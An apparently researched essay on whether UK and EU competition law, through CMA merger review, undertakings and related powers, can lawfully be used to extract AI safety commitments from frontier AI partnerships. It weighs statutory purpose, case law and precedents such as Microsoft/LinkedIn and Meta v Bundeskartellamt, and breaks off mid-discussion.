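# Competition law as leverage over frontier AI partnerships in the UK and the EU

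## Competition powers, AI partnerships and the CMA's foundation model reviews

Competition law lets public authorities stop companies from acquiring or abusing power over a market. In the United Kingdom, the Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) enforces most of it, along with much of consumer protection law. In the European Union, the main enforcer is the European Commission. Since late 2023, both authorities have looked into the deals that tie leading AI developers to a few large technology companies. The best known are Microsoft's investment in OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT, and Microsoft's 2024 hiring of the chief executive and other staff of Inflection AI, a smaller developer. The CMA closed both inquiries without imposing a remedy.

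A competition authority that can delay or block a deal has leverage over the companies involved. It might use that leverage to obtain promises about how a developer tests its models, whom it lets examine them and what it reports when they go wrong. But asking for such promises might be unlawful, because legislators gave the authorities these powers to protect competition, and courts can strike down decisions made for other purposes.

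Leverage here means an authority's ability to obtain something from a company by granting or withholding something the company wants. (In competition law, including the CMA's own papers, the word also means a company's use of power in one market to gain power in another.) An authority's leverage depends as much on the law as on how badly the company wants what the authority can grant. A company that badly wants clearance may still refuse a condition that it expects a court to quash.

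### Why developers trade shares and access for computing power

A foundation model is a large AI model, trained on broad data, that people can adapt to many tasks. Training one takes enormous computing power, or "compute", which comes from specialised processors called AI accelerator chips. According to the CMA's April 2024 update paper, *AI Foundation Models*, buyers reported long waits for the best chips, Nvidia remained the leading supplier, and only a handful of companies could rely on their own compute. Most developers rented it from cloud providers, chiefly Amazon, Microsoft and Google.

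A young developer seldom has the cash to pay for the compute it needs, so it offers shares and rights to a model that it has, or expects to have, and that other companies want to sell. A cloud company invests in return for a stake, and part of the investment may take the form of compute credits, which the developer spends on the investor's own machines. The developer may also license its model for use in the investor's products, or promise that no rival cloud will offer it. In 2024, as the CMA noted, Microsoft's cloud platform had exclusive third-party access to OpenAI's models, and Microsoft was building them into Office, Windows and Bing.

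Engineers are scarce too. The CMA cited press reports that OpenAI had offered Google researchers annual pay worth up to $10 million. A large company can also hire another company's team without buying the company, as Microsoft did with Inflection.

These deals are usually called AI partnerships. They link a developer to a larger company through investment, computing supply, licences or hiring, but stop short of full acquisition. The CMA's *AI Foundation Models Technical update report* (2024), the longer paper that accompanied the update, accepted that a partnership can give a developer scarce inputs and bring its models to market faster and more widely. Partnerships can still raise competition concerns because the supplier of the inputs is often a competitor as well. Microsoft, Google and Amazon all develop their own foundation models.

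### The powers at issue

Merger review is the power the CMA has used most visibly on AI partnerships. It applies only if a deal creates a relevant merger situation, which depends partly on how much control one company gains over another. The lowest level of control that counts is material influence, the ability to materially influence a company's commercial policy. After a full investigation, the CMA can block a merger or require remedies only if it finds a substantial lessening of competition. Companies can offer commitments to resolve its concerns, called undertakings in UK merger cases, and these become binding once the CMA accepts them. The Commission reviews mergers under a separate EU regulation with its own test of control.

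The UK's Competition Act 1998 and Articles 101 and 102 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union prohibit restrictive agreements and abuse of a dominant position. These prohibitions apply to companies' conduct, even when ownership does not change. A cartel breaks the rule on agreements, and a dominant company that forces customers to take a second product along with the first may break the rule on abuse. The CMA and the European Commission can each order the conduct to stop and fine a company up to 10% of its worldwide turnover.

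A market investigation lets the CMA examine a whole market without accusing anyone of an offence. An independent panel looks for features that harm competition and can order changes as far-reaching as the sale of a business. The Commission can run sector inquiries, which end in a report and may lead to individual cases, but they give it no direct power to reshape the market.

The newest UK power comes from the Digital Markets, Competition and Consumers Act, which was still a Bill during the foundation model reviews. Parliament passed it in May 2024, and its digital markets rules took effect in January 2025. The CMA may give a company strategic market status (SMS) if the company has substantial and entrenched market power and a strategic position in a digital activity, as the CMA (2024) put it in its AI strategic update. It can then impose conduct requirements, which apply only to that company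 and must be of the types and for the purposes listed in the statute. It can also observe a designated company's systems and, where appropriate, test them. Of the powers in the group, this one looks most like the access that safety evaluators ask for, though the CMA described its purpose as understanding how algorithms affect competition and consumers. The EU counterpart, the Digital Markets Act, works mainly through obligations that the legislature set in advance for large "gatekeeper" platforms.

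The CMA also enforces consumer law. The 2024 Act lets it find breaches and impose penalties itself, again up to 10% of worldwide turnover.

### What a safety commitment might cover

A safety commitment is a developer's binding or public promise to limit dangerous behaviour or misuse of its models. For example, the developer may promise to test models before release, give outside evaluators access or report serious incidents. Competition lawyers use "commitments" differently, to mean promises that address a concern about a market.

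Some safety promises concern how reliable a product is for its users. Foundation models sometimes produce confidently worded false statements, which developers call hallucinations. The CMA cited Air Canada, which was held responsible after its website chatbot gave a passenger wrong information. Existing consumer law covers much of this, because a trader has made a misleading statement to a customer.

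Other promises cover what a developer does to stop people from misusing its model, for example to commit fraud or write malware. The wrongdoer is often the developer's customer. The victim may be a consumer whom a scammer has deceived, in which case consumer law applies to some extent, or may not have bought anything from anyone.

The promises that matter most to people who worry about advanced AI concern severe harm to people who are not customers. A system that escapes its operators' control and damages a power grid harms everyone connected to the grid, whatever software they buy. The worst forms of misuse, such as help with a biological weapon, also belong here, so the categories overlap. The distinction still matters in law because competition and consumer authorities protect people as buyers and companies as rivals, and a bystander injured by a model is neither a buyer nor a rival.

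### The government's request and the review of 2023

In March 2023 the UK government published a white paper on AI regulation that asked existing regulators, including the CMA, to apply five principles within their own fields. These were safety, security and robustness; transparency and explainability; fairness; accountability; and the ability to challenge harmful outcomes and obtain redress. The request had no statutory basis. Nearly a year later the ministers for science and for business, Donelan and Badenoch (2024), in *Letter from DSIT and DBT Secretaries of State*, still described the framework as non-statutory for the time being and expected each regulator to interpret the principles "within their remits".

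The CMA responded on 4 May 2023 by opening a review. Its launch notice, *AI Foundation Models* (2023), set three themes: competition in developing the models, their effect on competition in other markets such as search and office software, and consumer protection. Under the heading "Areas not in focus", it listed matters that other authorities or the government were better placed to address. The list began with artificial general intelligence (AI able to match people across most kinds of intellectual work) and "wider issues of AI alignment" (the problem of making an AI system pursue the aims its developers intend). It also included jobs, intellectual property, data protection and most harmful online content.

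The CMA excluded alignment from its review only where it went beyond the issues already placed under consumer protection. Under that theme, the CMA proposed to ask whether market practices and incentives were leading to "accurate and safe foundation models". The review therefore still covered customer safety, as far as consumer law required it, while leaving harm to everyone else to other parts of government.

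The CMA published its findings on 18 September 2023, after hearing from more than 70 developers, business users, consumer groups, academics and others. Its full report, *AI Foundation Models* (2023), repeated that other regulators and the government were considering safety, security, privacy, copyright and human rights, and that the CMA had kept to the questions it was "mandated and best placed to address". The report ended with proposals for the industry, and the CMA's press notice, *Proposed principles to guide competitive AI markets and protect consumers*, listed seven: accountability, access, diversity, choice, flexibility, fair dealing and transparency. Sarah Cardell, the CMA's chief executive, said she hoped collaboration would suffice but that the CMA was ready to intervene where necessary.

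### Ninety partnerships and three risks

In the CMA's announcement of 11 April 2024, Cardell said, "When we started this work, we were curious," and added that the authority now had "real concerns". The CMA published the shorter update paper that day and the technical report on 16 April.

Developers had released more than 120 models since the September report, which brought the known total above 330, and many were open-source. But the CMA was concerned that the same few companies kept appearing at each stage of the business, from chips and cloud services to the phones and office software through which people use the models. It counted more than 90 partnerships and strategic investments involving Google, Apple, Microsoft, Meta, Amazon and Nvidia.

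The CMA compiled that figure from public sources going back to 2019. It defined partnerships broadly, and its maps of these relationships included anything that either company publicly described as a partnership or collaboration. The count includes supplies of computing power, such as Microsoft's to OpenAI and Amazon's and Google's to Anthropic, as well as data deals (Google and Reddit), the listing of one company's model on another's cloud (Google and Mistral), and ordinary funding rounds with several investors. It also covers companies that only use foundation models or supply tools for them. Most of the deals did not appear to involve a stake of 50% or more. The figure is therefore evidence of how densely connected the sector had become by early 2024, and the CMA did not claim that it showed 90 disguised takeovers, which it does not.

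The CMA identified three interlinked risks. First, companies that control critical inputs may restrict access to them to protect themselves from competition. For example, a cloud provider short of chips might withhold computing power from a developer whose model threatens its own. Second, powerful incumbents could use their position with consumers or businesses to distort the choice of AI services, such as by preinstalling their own model on phones or making a rival's model work badly with their office software. Third, partnerships could reinforce or extend existing market power along the whole value chain, because an incumbent that both supplies a developer with computing power and controls its route to customers has two ways to influence it.

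Data can increase the advantage. If exclusive access to a leading model improves a company's search engine, more people use the engine, and the data they generate may help improve the next model. The CMA warned that this kind of feedback could tip markets towards one or a few providers, though it did not find that this had happened.

The CMA said it would worry most about partnerships in which one side already had power over a critical input or a downstream market, the models were highly capable, or one side gained influence over the other's development work. It also suspected that companies had structured some deals to avoid merger control. It promised to step up its merger reviews, partly to learn which arrangements the rules covered, and conceded that some arrangements might cause problems that merger control could not remedy. The CMA was interested in highly capable models because of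 their commercial potential, and its factors did not include danger to the public.

### The six principles

In the April papers, the CMA also settled its principles, merging "flexibility" into "choice" to leave six. The law firm Hogan Lovells observed in *UK CMA publishes AI Foundation Models update paper* that the new version put more emphasis on monitoring powerful partnerships and integrated companies.

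| Principle | What the CMA wants to see |
|---|---|
| Access | Developers can obtain data, computing power, expertise and funding without undue restrictions, and early leaders do not gain an entrenched advantage. |
| Diversity | Businesses and consumers have a variety of models to choose from, both open and closed, and the market sustains a range of business models. |
| Choice | Customers can decide how to use models, switch between services and take their data with them. |
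| Fair dealing | Companies do not engage in anti-competitive bundling, tying or favouring of their own products, or use partnerships to insulate themselves from competition. |
| Transparency | Developers tell the businesses that deploy their models about risks and limitations, and those businesses tell users. |
| Accountability | Developers and deployers answer for what the models produce and take responsibility for what they control. |

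Four of the six principles concern competition. The other two, transparency and accountability, relate more closely to safety, and some of the evidence behind them was directly about it. The CMA reasoned that a business cannot know the full risk of offering a model to consumers unless it can see how the developer built it and on what data. Developers told officials about red teaming, in which testers attack a model to find its faults. One said that bad actors can strip the safeguards from an open-source model and run it on their own hardware, where nobody can monitor them. Another contributor argued that openness exposes a model to outside scrutiny and so improves later versions. The CMA did not take a side. It wrote that open and closed models both carry risks that need technical and policy mitigations, and that it would be concerned if the range of models narrowed so far that customers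 had less choice.

The principles are not legally binding. The CMA "urged" companies to align their practices with them but set no penalty for failing to do so. A company that ignores the transparency principle breaks no law unless it also breaches another rule, such as the consumer rules on misleading statements. Nor can the principles turn a request for safety testing into a legal duty. They still have some practical weight, because the CMA said in 2023 that they would inform its approach when it took up its digital markets powers. Companies can therefore use them to judge where an investigation is likely to start.

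### Safety in the papers of 2024

The update paper stated the limits of the CMA's role more plainly than the launch notice had. Safety, data protection and intellectual property were "not directly within" its remit of competition and consumer protection, the CMA wrote, but it claimed a role in the debate where they overlapped with that remit. It said heavy rules could hurt competition if only large companies could afford to comply, while well-aimed rules that made models safer and more reliable could help competition by raising consumer confidence. It added that healthy competition could give companies a reason to improve safety. The CMA offered no evidence for this last claim. The claim is most plausible where customers can notice the improvement, but a buyer has little way of telling whether one model is less likely than another to help a stranger build a weapon.

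In their letter of February 2024, the ministers Donelan and Badenoch asked the CMA for an update on its strategy by 30 April. In an annex, they suggested that it describe the steps it was taking to adopt the white paper's principles, with concrete examples where possible. They also suggested that it cover its work on risks within its remit, which might range from bias to cyber security and misuse by bad actors.

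The CMA replied in its AI strategic update of 29 April, where it addressed the point about principles mostly with its own six. It called these a complement to the government's set, focused on well-functioning markets. The government's principle of safety, security and robustness appears only in a footnote that lists all five, and the CMA did not explain how it would apply that principle. In the main text, it mentions safety alongside data protection, security and copyright as other policy areas on which it must stay connected with fellow regulators. On misuse, it kept to its consumer role and discussed false information and fraud. Safety comes first in the document's list of principles for how CMA staff use AI tools in their own work.

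The letter had left the form and substance of the reply to the CMA as an independent regulator, so the CMA did not disobey it. The reply is good evidence of how the CMA understood its job in 2024, but weaker evidence of what the statutes allow. An authority may choose to stay well inside its legal limits, and a strategy paper does not determine how a court would read the statutes.

The published timetable of the CMA's foundation model review ends with the technical report of April 2024. In July 2024 the CMA, the European Commission and the two US competition agencies issued a joint statement on competition in generative AI. The CMA writes on the review's case page, *AI Foundation Models* (2023), that it continues to monitor AI markets for their effects on consumers, competition, investment, productivity and growth, is building this work into its other functions, and may publish further updates.

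## The case that competition powers are confined to market questions

On one reading of the law, the CMA stayed out of AI safety in 2024 because it had to. Parliament gave it the power to decide a question about competition and to remedy competition problems, and the courts do not let a public body use a power for a purpose other than the one it was given for. If this is right, a safety commitment that the CMA extracts through a merger review is unlawful even if everyone involved supports it. Much the same argument applies to the European Commission.

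### How Parliament narrowed the test

UK merger law once allowed the authorities to consider safety. Under the Fair Trading Act 1973, they judged mergers by the public interest and had to consider every matter that seemed relevant to them. *Should Competition Monopolise Merger Policy?* (Vickers, 2024) describes how officials advised, ministers decided, and the courts had little role. John Vickers, an economist, spent five years at the Office of Fair Trading, one of the CMA's predecessors. A minister who feared a new technology could presumably have asked for conditions on a merger.

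Ministers began to focus on competition before the law required it. In 1984 Norman Tebbit announced that he would refer mergers for full investigation primarily on competition grounds. Six years later Peter Lilley tried to add scrutiny of takeovers by foreign state-owned companies. Alex Chisholm, the CMA's chief executive in 2014, recalled in *Alex Chisholm speaks about public interest and competition-based merger control* that Lilley's policy was short-lived, partly because the investigations found no adverse effects. The Enterprise Act 2002 then replaced the public interest test with one based on whether a merger would substantially lessen competition. It also moved most decisions from ministers to independent authorities, subject to review by the Competition Appeal Tribunal, a specialist court. All the parties in Parliament broadly supported the change.

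This history matters because UK courts interpret a power by the purpose of the Act that grants it. Parliament had a test wide enough to cover safety and repealed it. Where it wanted other aims to count, such as media plurality, it named them and let ministers intervene. If the CMA made safety testing a condition of clearance, it would be reclaiming a discretion that Parliament removed.

### From the harm to the remedy

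The Act ties each remedy to a competitive harm. *Merger remedies* (2025), the CMA's guidance for companies, explains that if a full (phase 2) investigation finds a substantial lessening of competition, sections 35 and 36 require the CMA to decide what action to take against that lessening and "any adverse effect resulting from it". Section 41 requires the CMA to act. In *Part 3 Mergers* (2006), an older version of the Act's text that still refers to the CMA's predecessor, this duty arises only after a published report has found an anti-competitive outcome.

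Companies can avoid phase 2 by offering undertakings at the end of phase 1, the shorter first investigation. Section 73, headed *Undertakings in lieu of references under section 22(1), 33(1), 68B or 68C*, lets the CMA accept undertakings for the purpose of remedying, mitigating or preventing the lessening of competition or its adverse effects. The CMA's template for these documents repeats that purpose. For market investigations, section 154, reproduced in Better Regulation's *Undertakings in lieu of market investigation references* (2014), similarly lets the CMA accept undertakings that address harm to customers, but only so far as the harm results from the adverse effect on competition.

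The "it" in "resulting from it" means the loss of competition, which is narrower than the merger. Suppose a cloud company buys a developer and gives it ten times as much computing power, and the developer trains a model that helps someone attack a water system. The merger contributed to the danger, but the loss of competition did not, because an independent developer with the same computing power would have posed the same danger. The CMA could act only if weaker competition had itself made the model less safe, and that argument depends on treating safety as an aspect of product quality.

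The Act does let the CMA consider some wider benefits. These "relevant customer benefits" are lower prices, higher quality, greater choice or more innovation for the merging companies' customers. In 2017 the CMA cleared a merger between two Manchester hospital trusts, even though it would lessen competition, because improvements in patients' access and treatment would outweigh the harm. Vickers notes that the CMA will also count the benefit to UK consumers of lower carbon emissions. The competition test is therefore broader than its defenders sometimes suggest. But these benefits must come from the merger itself, and the CMA can use them only to soften or drop a remedy, not to demand an extra promise from the companies.

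### When an authority uses its power for the wrong purpose

The general rule comes from *Padfield v Minister of Agriculture* (1968), in which the House of Lords held that a minister must use even a broadly worded discretion to promote the policy and objects of the Act, and that the courts decide what these are. Dairy farmers in south-east England had complained that the milk marketing scheme paid them too little compared with farmers elsewhere. The minister had discretion to send the complaint to a committee of investigation, but he refused, partly because people would then expect him to carry out whatever the committee recommended.

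*Congreve v Home Office*, a Court of Appeal decision of 1976, is closer to leverage. The government had announced that a colour television licence would rise from £12 to £18 on 1 April 1975, and thousands of people bought new licences early at the old price. The Home Office, which had the power to revoke licences, threatened to revoke theirs unless they paid the extra £6. The court ruled that the Home Office could not lawfully use that threat to obtain money it had no right to demand.

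A CMA official who told a developer to accept outside safety testing or face a months-long phase 2 investigation would be doing something similar. The comparison is strongest if the CMA has no real competition concern. If it has one, the prospect of phase 2 is legitimate, and only the safety-testing condition is doubtful.

Under section 120 of the Enterprise Act, anyone aggrieved by a merger decision can ask the Tribunal to review it on the principles of judicial review. The Tribunal can quash the decision and send it back. In *Merger control and public policy*, a speech he gave in 2024 as chair of the CMA's panel of independent decision-makers, Martin Coleman named this review as one of the ways the system keeps the CMA within its statutory powers.

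The Tribunal does not rehear cases from scratch. Its recent *Spreadex* judgment upheld the CMA's decision to unwind a completed acquisition, and a law-firm update on Mondaq (2026) described the Tribunal's review as a narrow backstop. This gives a safety condition limited protection, because courts defer to the CMA mostly on evidence and economic judgement, and the purpose of a power is a question of law. The outcome is harder to predict if the CMA gives a competition reason for the condition. The Tribunal would then have to decide whether that reason is genuine and whether the evidence supports it, and it is likely to give the CMA more latitude on the evidence.

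### What the European Commission has declined to decide

The test in the EU Merger Regulation of 2004 is whether a merger would significantly impede effective competition. In an earlier version, it was whether the merger would create or strengthen a dominant position. Vickers reads the current wording, in light of a 2023 judgment on a UK telecoms merger, as a general test of whether a merger lessens competition. The Regulation leaves other interests largely to national governments, which may act under Article 21(4) to protect public security, media plurality, the prudential rules for financial companies and other legitimate interests.

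The EU's limits on remedies resemble the British ones. In *Gencor v Commission*, a 1999 judgment about a platinum merger, the EU's lower court held that the Commission may accept only commitments that can make the merger compatible with the common market. Compatibility depends on the competition test. The EU courts can also annul a decision for misuse of powers, a ground listed in the EU treaties that resembles the British rule on improper purposes.

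People have often asked EU institutions to consider harms other than those to competition. In *Asnef-Equifax* (2006), a case about a register through which Spanish lenders shared information on borrowers, the Court of Justice remarked that the sensitivity of personal data was not, as such, a matter for competition law and that data protection law could deal with it. The remark was brief, and the words "as such" leave open the possibility that a privacy problem is also a competition problem.

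The Commission took the same approach in 2014 when it approved Facebook's purchase of WhatsApp without conditions. It examined whether WhatsApp's data could strengthen Facebook's position in online advertising and found no serious competition concern. It said that any privacy concern about Facebook holding more data fell under the data protection rules.

Bayer's takeover of Monsanto, which the Commission approved in 2018, is closer to the worries about frontier AI because objectors feared harm to health and the environment that would reach well beyond the companies' customers. Many petitioners wrote to the Commission, which replied that it had to assess the merger on competition grounds and that European and national rules on food safety, consumer protection, the environment and the climate covered their other concerns. The Commission required Bayer to sell businesses, including seed and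 herbicide businesses, to preserve competition, and took no position on whether the products were safe.

In each of these matters the institution could point to another body of law that dealt with the harm. For frontier AI, doing so is easier in the EU, which has an AI Act, than in the UK, which has no equivalent statute. A supporter of the narrow view would reply that a gap in one statute does not enlarge the powers in another. That is a good legal answer, but it leaves the people at risk no better protected. The Court of Justice has also softened its position since *Asnef-Equifax*. In *Meta v Bundeskartellamt* (2023) it let a competition authority consider a breach of data protection law when assessing an abuse of dominance.

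### Behavioural remedies since December 2025

The CMA now has more freedom to accept merging companies' promises about their conduct. It has long preferred structural remedies, such as blocking a merger or requiring the sale of a business, because these protect rivalry directly and need little supervision. In guidance that took effect on 19 December 2025, the CMA keeps this preference but accepts that behavioural remedies, which constrain what a company does after the merger, can also be effective.

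The CMA distinguishes between enabling and controlling remedies. Enabling remedies remove obstacles to rivalry, for example by making the merged company supply its competitors with an input they need. Controlling remedies, such as price caps, limit the damage without restoring rivalry, so the CMA is unlikely to accept them except for a limited time or where nothing else would work. In an AI partnership, an enabling remedy might require a cloud company to offer rival developers computing power on the same terms as its partner. A promise to test models for biological weapons risks fits neither description, because the danger it addresses does not come from a loss of competition.

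The CMA has probably gone furthest in the merger of Vodafone and Three, which cut the number of UK mobile networks from four to three. In 2024 it accepted a binding eight-year programme of network investment, along with temporary price caps on some retail plans and pre-agreed terms for wholesale customers. The CMA justified the investment by its effect on rivalry. It expected that a larger network would give the merged company a reason to attract customers with better offers, and that its rivals would respond. The deal can still look like a trade of competition for a public good, and Vickers, writing before the final decision, said it appeared to be "extra investment in return for extra market power". But even if the CMA's prediction proves wrong, its stated reason for accepting the investment was that it would increase competition. The case shows that a competition argument can support a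 broad remedy, but it doesn't support imposing a remedy without such an argument.

A safety promise would also face practical objections. The CMA worries about behavioural remedies that it cannot specify clearly or monitor, that companies can get around, or that distort the market. It says, for example, that a promise of access on "fair and reasonable" terms may be too vague to enforce. "Appropriate safety testing" is even vaguer. The CMA finds monitoring easier where an industry has a regulator with the right expertise and powers. Mobile networks have Ofcom, but foundation models have no comparable regulator in the UK.

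Late in 2025 the CMA rejected an offer of behavioural commitments in the merger of the picture agencies Getty Images and Shutterstock. According to another law-firm update on Mondaq, one reason was that the offer did not address the competition concerns at their source. If a promise about the market under review can fail for that reason, a promise about a different kind of harm has little chance of being accepted.

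### Expertise, predictability and mandate

A policy argument supports the legal one. Vickers contends that politicians should take responsibility for broad or ill-defined aims, because unelected specialists have no democratic mandate to decide what the public interest requires. Courts also cannot easily supervise such decisions unless the procedure was unfair or the result irrational. On his account, the CMA's independence depends on the narrow test, because an authority that starts to weigh competition against safety, jobs or national strength gives ministers a good reason to take the decisions back.

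Limited expertise is another reason to confine competition powers to market questions. Coleman describes a panel drawn from business, the professions, universities and consumer advocacy. Its members can assess whether a merger will raise prices, but they have no obvious qualification to say how many weeks of testing a new model needs. He compares a competition authority to a car mechanic, who makes sure the vehicle works but has no say in where it goes. Lack of expertise is a weaker objection than lack of mandate, because the CMA could hire specialists or rely on other bodies.

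Companies also want to know the rules before they agree a deal. Coleman said the CMA tries to minimise trade-offs between objectives because they make outcomes harder to predict. Chisholm warned that once an authority admits one exception, pressure builds for more. He cited Peter Mandelson, a former business secretary, who thought a public interest test would expose governments to lobbying and short-term populist pressure.

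Vickers also warns that if a promise of extra investment helps to win approval, a company has a reason to hold back investment beforehand so that it has more to offer. An AI developer could likewise postpone safety tests it would otherwise have run, so that it could offer them as concessions in a merger review.

Merger control would also be a patchy way to regulate safety. In the year before Coleman spoke, the CMA opened phase 1 investigations into 54 of about 50,000 deals worldwide and sent three to phase 2. A developer that trained a dangerous model without making a deal would escape merger review altogether.

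Vickers concedes that no general theorem gives other aims zero weight. He thinks governments have made environmental policy far too lax, but still doubts that competition authorities should make up for it. His argument is about how legislators should divide responsibilities. It supports a separate safety regulator at least as well as leaving developers alone, and it would not decide a court case unless the statutory wording supported it.

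### Promises that companies volunteer

The hardest case for the narrow view is a company that volunteers a safety promise. Every phase 1 undertaking is voluntary in this sense, since the CMA cannot ordinarily impose a remedy at that stage. Under section 89 of the Act, in *Part 3 Mergers*, an undertaking can go beyond the measures in Schedule 8, which lists what the CMA can order. The government's explanatory notes to the *Enterprise Act 2002* (2002) confirm that companies can promise things that a final order could not contain. A developer could therefore commit to external safety testing in an undertaking even if Schedule 8 did not cover it.

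Section 89 widens what an undertaking may contain, but under section 73 the CMA may still accept one only if it resolves a competition concern. A safety promise cannot make up for a weak competition remedy, and if the other terms already resolve the concern, the promise serves no purpose that the Act recognises. The CMA also says that a remedy should contain only what is necessary to deal with the competitive harm. That rule mainly protects the companies, and they may be willing to waive it, but their consent cannot give the CMA a power that Parliament withheld.

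EU law allows slightly more when companies offer commitments voluntarily. In *Commission v Alrosa* (2010), an antitrust case about the supply of rough diamonds, the Court of Justice accepted that companies offering commitments may concede more than the Commission could have imposed after a full investigation. But the Court still assessed the commitments against the competition concerns that the Commission had raised, so the judgment does not clearly allow commitments that address other problems.

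Relying on an unrelated promise would be riskier for the CMA than merely receiving it. The closest British authority comes from planning law. In a 2019 Supreme Court case, a wind turbine developer had offered to pay 4% of its turnover into a local community fund, and the council counted this in favour of granting permission. The court held that the council should have ignored the offer, because it served no planning purpose and did not relate to the use of the land. The permission was unlawful even though the developer had offered the money freely. A court might distinguish merger law, which has its own statute, but a rival could still use the case to challenge a clearance that the CMA had granted partly because of a safety promise.

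If nobody challenged the decision in time, the promise might survive. The deadline is strict. When the catering company Aramark tried to contest an order to sell a business it had bought, it filed just under a day late and the Tribunal refused to extend the deadline, according to an article on Mondaq. A developer that had just won clearance would have no reason to sue. But if it later broke the promise and the CMA went to court, the developer could argue that the CMA never had the power to accept that clause. It is uncertain whether a judge would let a company attack its own undertaking, and the CMA would find out only when it needed to enforce the promise.

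A developer can also voluntarily publish a safety promise during a merger review. This is lawful as long as the CMA does not ask for the promise as a condition of clearance or consider it in its decision, but the CMA then cannot use its merger powers to enforce it. The narrow view is more permissive about terms that serve both competition and safety. Suppose a merged company had to let business customers test its model against rival models before they signed a contract. The tests might expose dangerous faults as well as help customers to switch. The CMA could accept that term if it addressed a competition problem the CMA had found, and the safety benefit would not make the term unlawful.

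## The case that competition powers can carry safety commitments

People who take a broader view of competition law think that many terms can serve competition and safety at once. They accept that the CMA may not use its powers for an improper purpose, but they deny that safety is always a separate purpose. Customers want products that work and do no damage, and companies compete to supply them. A company that no longer faces strong competition can cut back on safety just as it can raise prices. If a merger or an abuse of dominance has that effect, a promise to keep up safety testing would remedy a competitive harm, and Parliament would not need to change the law.

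Competition authorities have taken this reasoning furthest in cases about personal data. Germany's Bundeskartellamt treated Facebook's data terms as an abuse of dominance, and the CMA put privacy criteria into a settlement with Google. In the debate about AI, the AI Now Institute and the Open Markets Institute, two US groups critical of concentrated corporate power, have called for tougher competition enforcement. Their arguments lend some support to this case, but tougher enforcement is not the same as writing safety tests into a merger settlement. Supporters of that step have to reason from the privacy cases.

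### Safety as something customers buy

Competition authorities look at more than price. If two airlines merge and then run fewer flights at the same fare, passengers are worse off. Looking beyond price became more pressing with online services, because many are free to users and companies compete on other things, which may include privacy.

The European Commission accepted this in 2016, when it reviewed Microsoft's $26 billion purchase of LinkedIn. It said in its press release, *Mergers*, that privacy concerns as such fall outside EU competition law, but that they can count if consumers see privacy as a significant part of quality and the merging companies compete on it. The Commission found that privacy was an important parameter of competition between professional social networks such as LinkedIn.

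Microsoft had no professional network of its own, so buying LinkedIn did not combine two rivals. The danger was that Microsoft would use Windows and Office to promote LinkedIn and squeeze out other networks, some of which, such as Germany's Xing, appeared to offer more privacy. To win approval, Microsoft promised to let LinkedIn's rivals work with its products, let computer makers leave LinkedIn off Windows and let users remove it (Fortune, 2016). These promises did not cover LinkedIn's own privacy terms. The Commission protected privacy by protecting the rivals that offered it. A case about AI safety could end the same way, with a remedy that keeps a careful developer in business without requiring anyone to run a safety test.

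Google made something closer to a direct promise when it bought Fitbit, a maker of fitness trackers. The Commission cleared the deal in December 2020 after Google undertook not to use European users' Fitbit health data for advertising for ten years, and to store that data separately. These commitments addressed the Commission's concern that the data would give Google a further advantage over other sellers of online advertising, though they resemble privacy conditions. The Commission would have had little reason to ask the same of a buyer with no advertising business, even one that handled health data carelessly.

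The CMA has drawn a similar connection for AI. Its 2023 report, quoted in Cleary Gottlieb's *CMA Publishes Initial Report on AI Foundation Models* (2023), warned that people could face false information and AI-enabled fraud if competition is weak or developers neglect consumer law. The warning combines two causes and does not show that weak competition alone would have this effect. Some commentators would leave the problem entirely to consumer law. Tech Policy Press' *The Global AI Conundrum for Antitrust Agencies* expects product safety to arise as a consumer protection issue, mostly where companies turn models into finished products. The CMA also enforces consumer law, so it may not need to stretch its merger powers to deal with an unreliable chatbot.

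### A worked example: Alder and Birch merge

Two imaginary developers, Alder and Birch, sell models to banks and hospitals. Both run reliability tests, which measure how often a model misreads a document or invents a figure, and both publish the results because customers compare them. Alder spends £20 million a year on testing. If it stopped, it would lose customers who bring in £30 million of profit a year. Customers accounting for £18 million of that profit would go to Birch, and the rest to other developers. Alder would lose more than it saved, so it keeps testing.

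Then the two companies merge. The merged company loses nothing when a customer leaves Alder for Birch, provided Birch earns the same profit on that customer. Dropping Alder's reliability tests would now cost it only £12 million and still save £20 million. The merger has created a reason to cut quality, and the CMA could treat this like a reason to raise prices.

Alder also spends £10 million a year testing whether its model would help a stranger make a pathogen more dangerous. No bank or hospital chooses a model because of these tests, so Alder would lose no customers by stopping them. It runs them because its founders care about the danger, or because they fear bad publicity or future regulation.

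| | Reliability testing | Pathogen testing |
|---|---|---|
| Yearly saving if Alder stops | £20 million | £10 million |
| Yearly profit lost by stopping, before the merger | £30 million | None |
| Yearly profit lost by stopping, after the merger | £12 million | None |
| Does the merger change the financial incentive? | Yes | No |

The merged company may well drop the pathogen tests, perhaps because its new managers care less than Alder's founders did. The harm to the public could far exceed £10 million. But the loss of competition between Alder and Birch would not have caused the cut, because competition was never the reason for the tests. The people at risk are not customers, so they cannot take their business elsewhere, and no buyer pays to protect them.

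In real markets, some buyers may care whether a model could be misused to harm other people. A hospital might worry about a lawsuit or scandal if its supplier's model helped someone commit a massacre. A government department might refuse to buy any model that had not passed misuse tests. If Alder and Birch competed for such contracts, misuse testing would become part of the quality they offered, and the CMA could consider a loss of it. People outside the contract would then benefit because buyers wanted the testing. The CMA would need evidence that buyers did want it, such as tender documents that award points for misuse testing, or internal emails about a contract that one developer lost because its tests were weaker.

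The two kinds of testing also overlap. Testers who try to make a bank's assistant ignore its instructions may find a weakness that a fraudster or a terrorist could exploit. A promise to keep running those tests would protect both the bank and the public, although only the harm to the bank could justify the promise.

Even a sound finding of harm might not lead to a promise to maintain testing. The CMA could restore the rivalry by blocking the merger or requiring the merged company to sell Birch, without specifying any tests. Such a promise looks more like a controlling remedy, which the CMA is reluctant to accept. The companies might also argue that a combined testing team would make their models more reliable. The quality argument is therefore more useful for establishing a competition concern than for securing a safety commitment.

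### Breach of another law as evidence of abuse

In an abuse-of-dominance case, a competition authority may be able to rely on rules that another regulator enforces. The leading judgment is *Meta v Bundeskartellamt*, which the Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU) issued in July 2023.

The case began with Facebook's terms of use, which required users to let the company collect data about them from other websites and apps, and from its other services such as Instagram and WhatsApp, and link it to their Facebook accounts. In February 2019 the Bundeskartellamt prohibited the company from imposing this condition on users in Germany and from processing the data without their consent. It reasoned that the terms abused Facebook's dominant position because they were inconsistent with the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main data protection law. Taylor Wessing's *ECJ decision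 in the Facebook case* (2023) recounts some commentators' objection that competition law is not a general tool for solving data protection problems. The company, now called Meta, sued in Düsseldorf, and the court there asked the CJEU whether a competition authority could rule on compliance with the GDPR.

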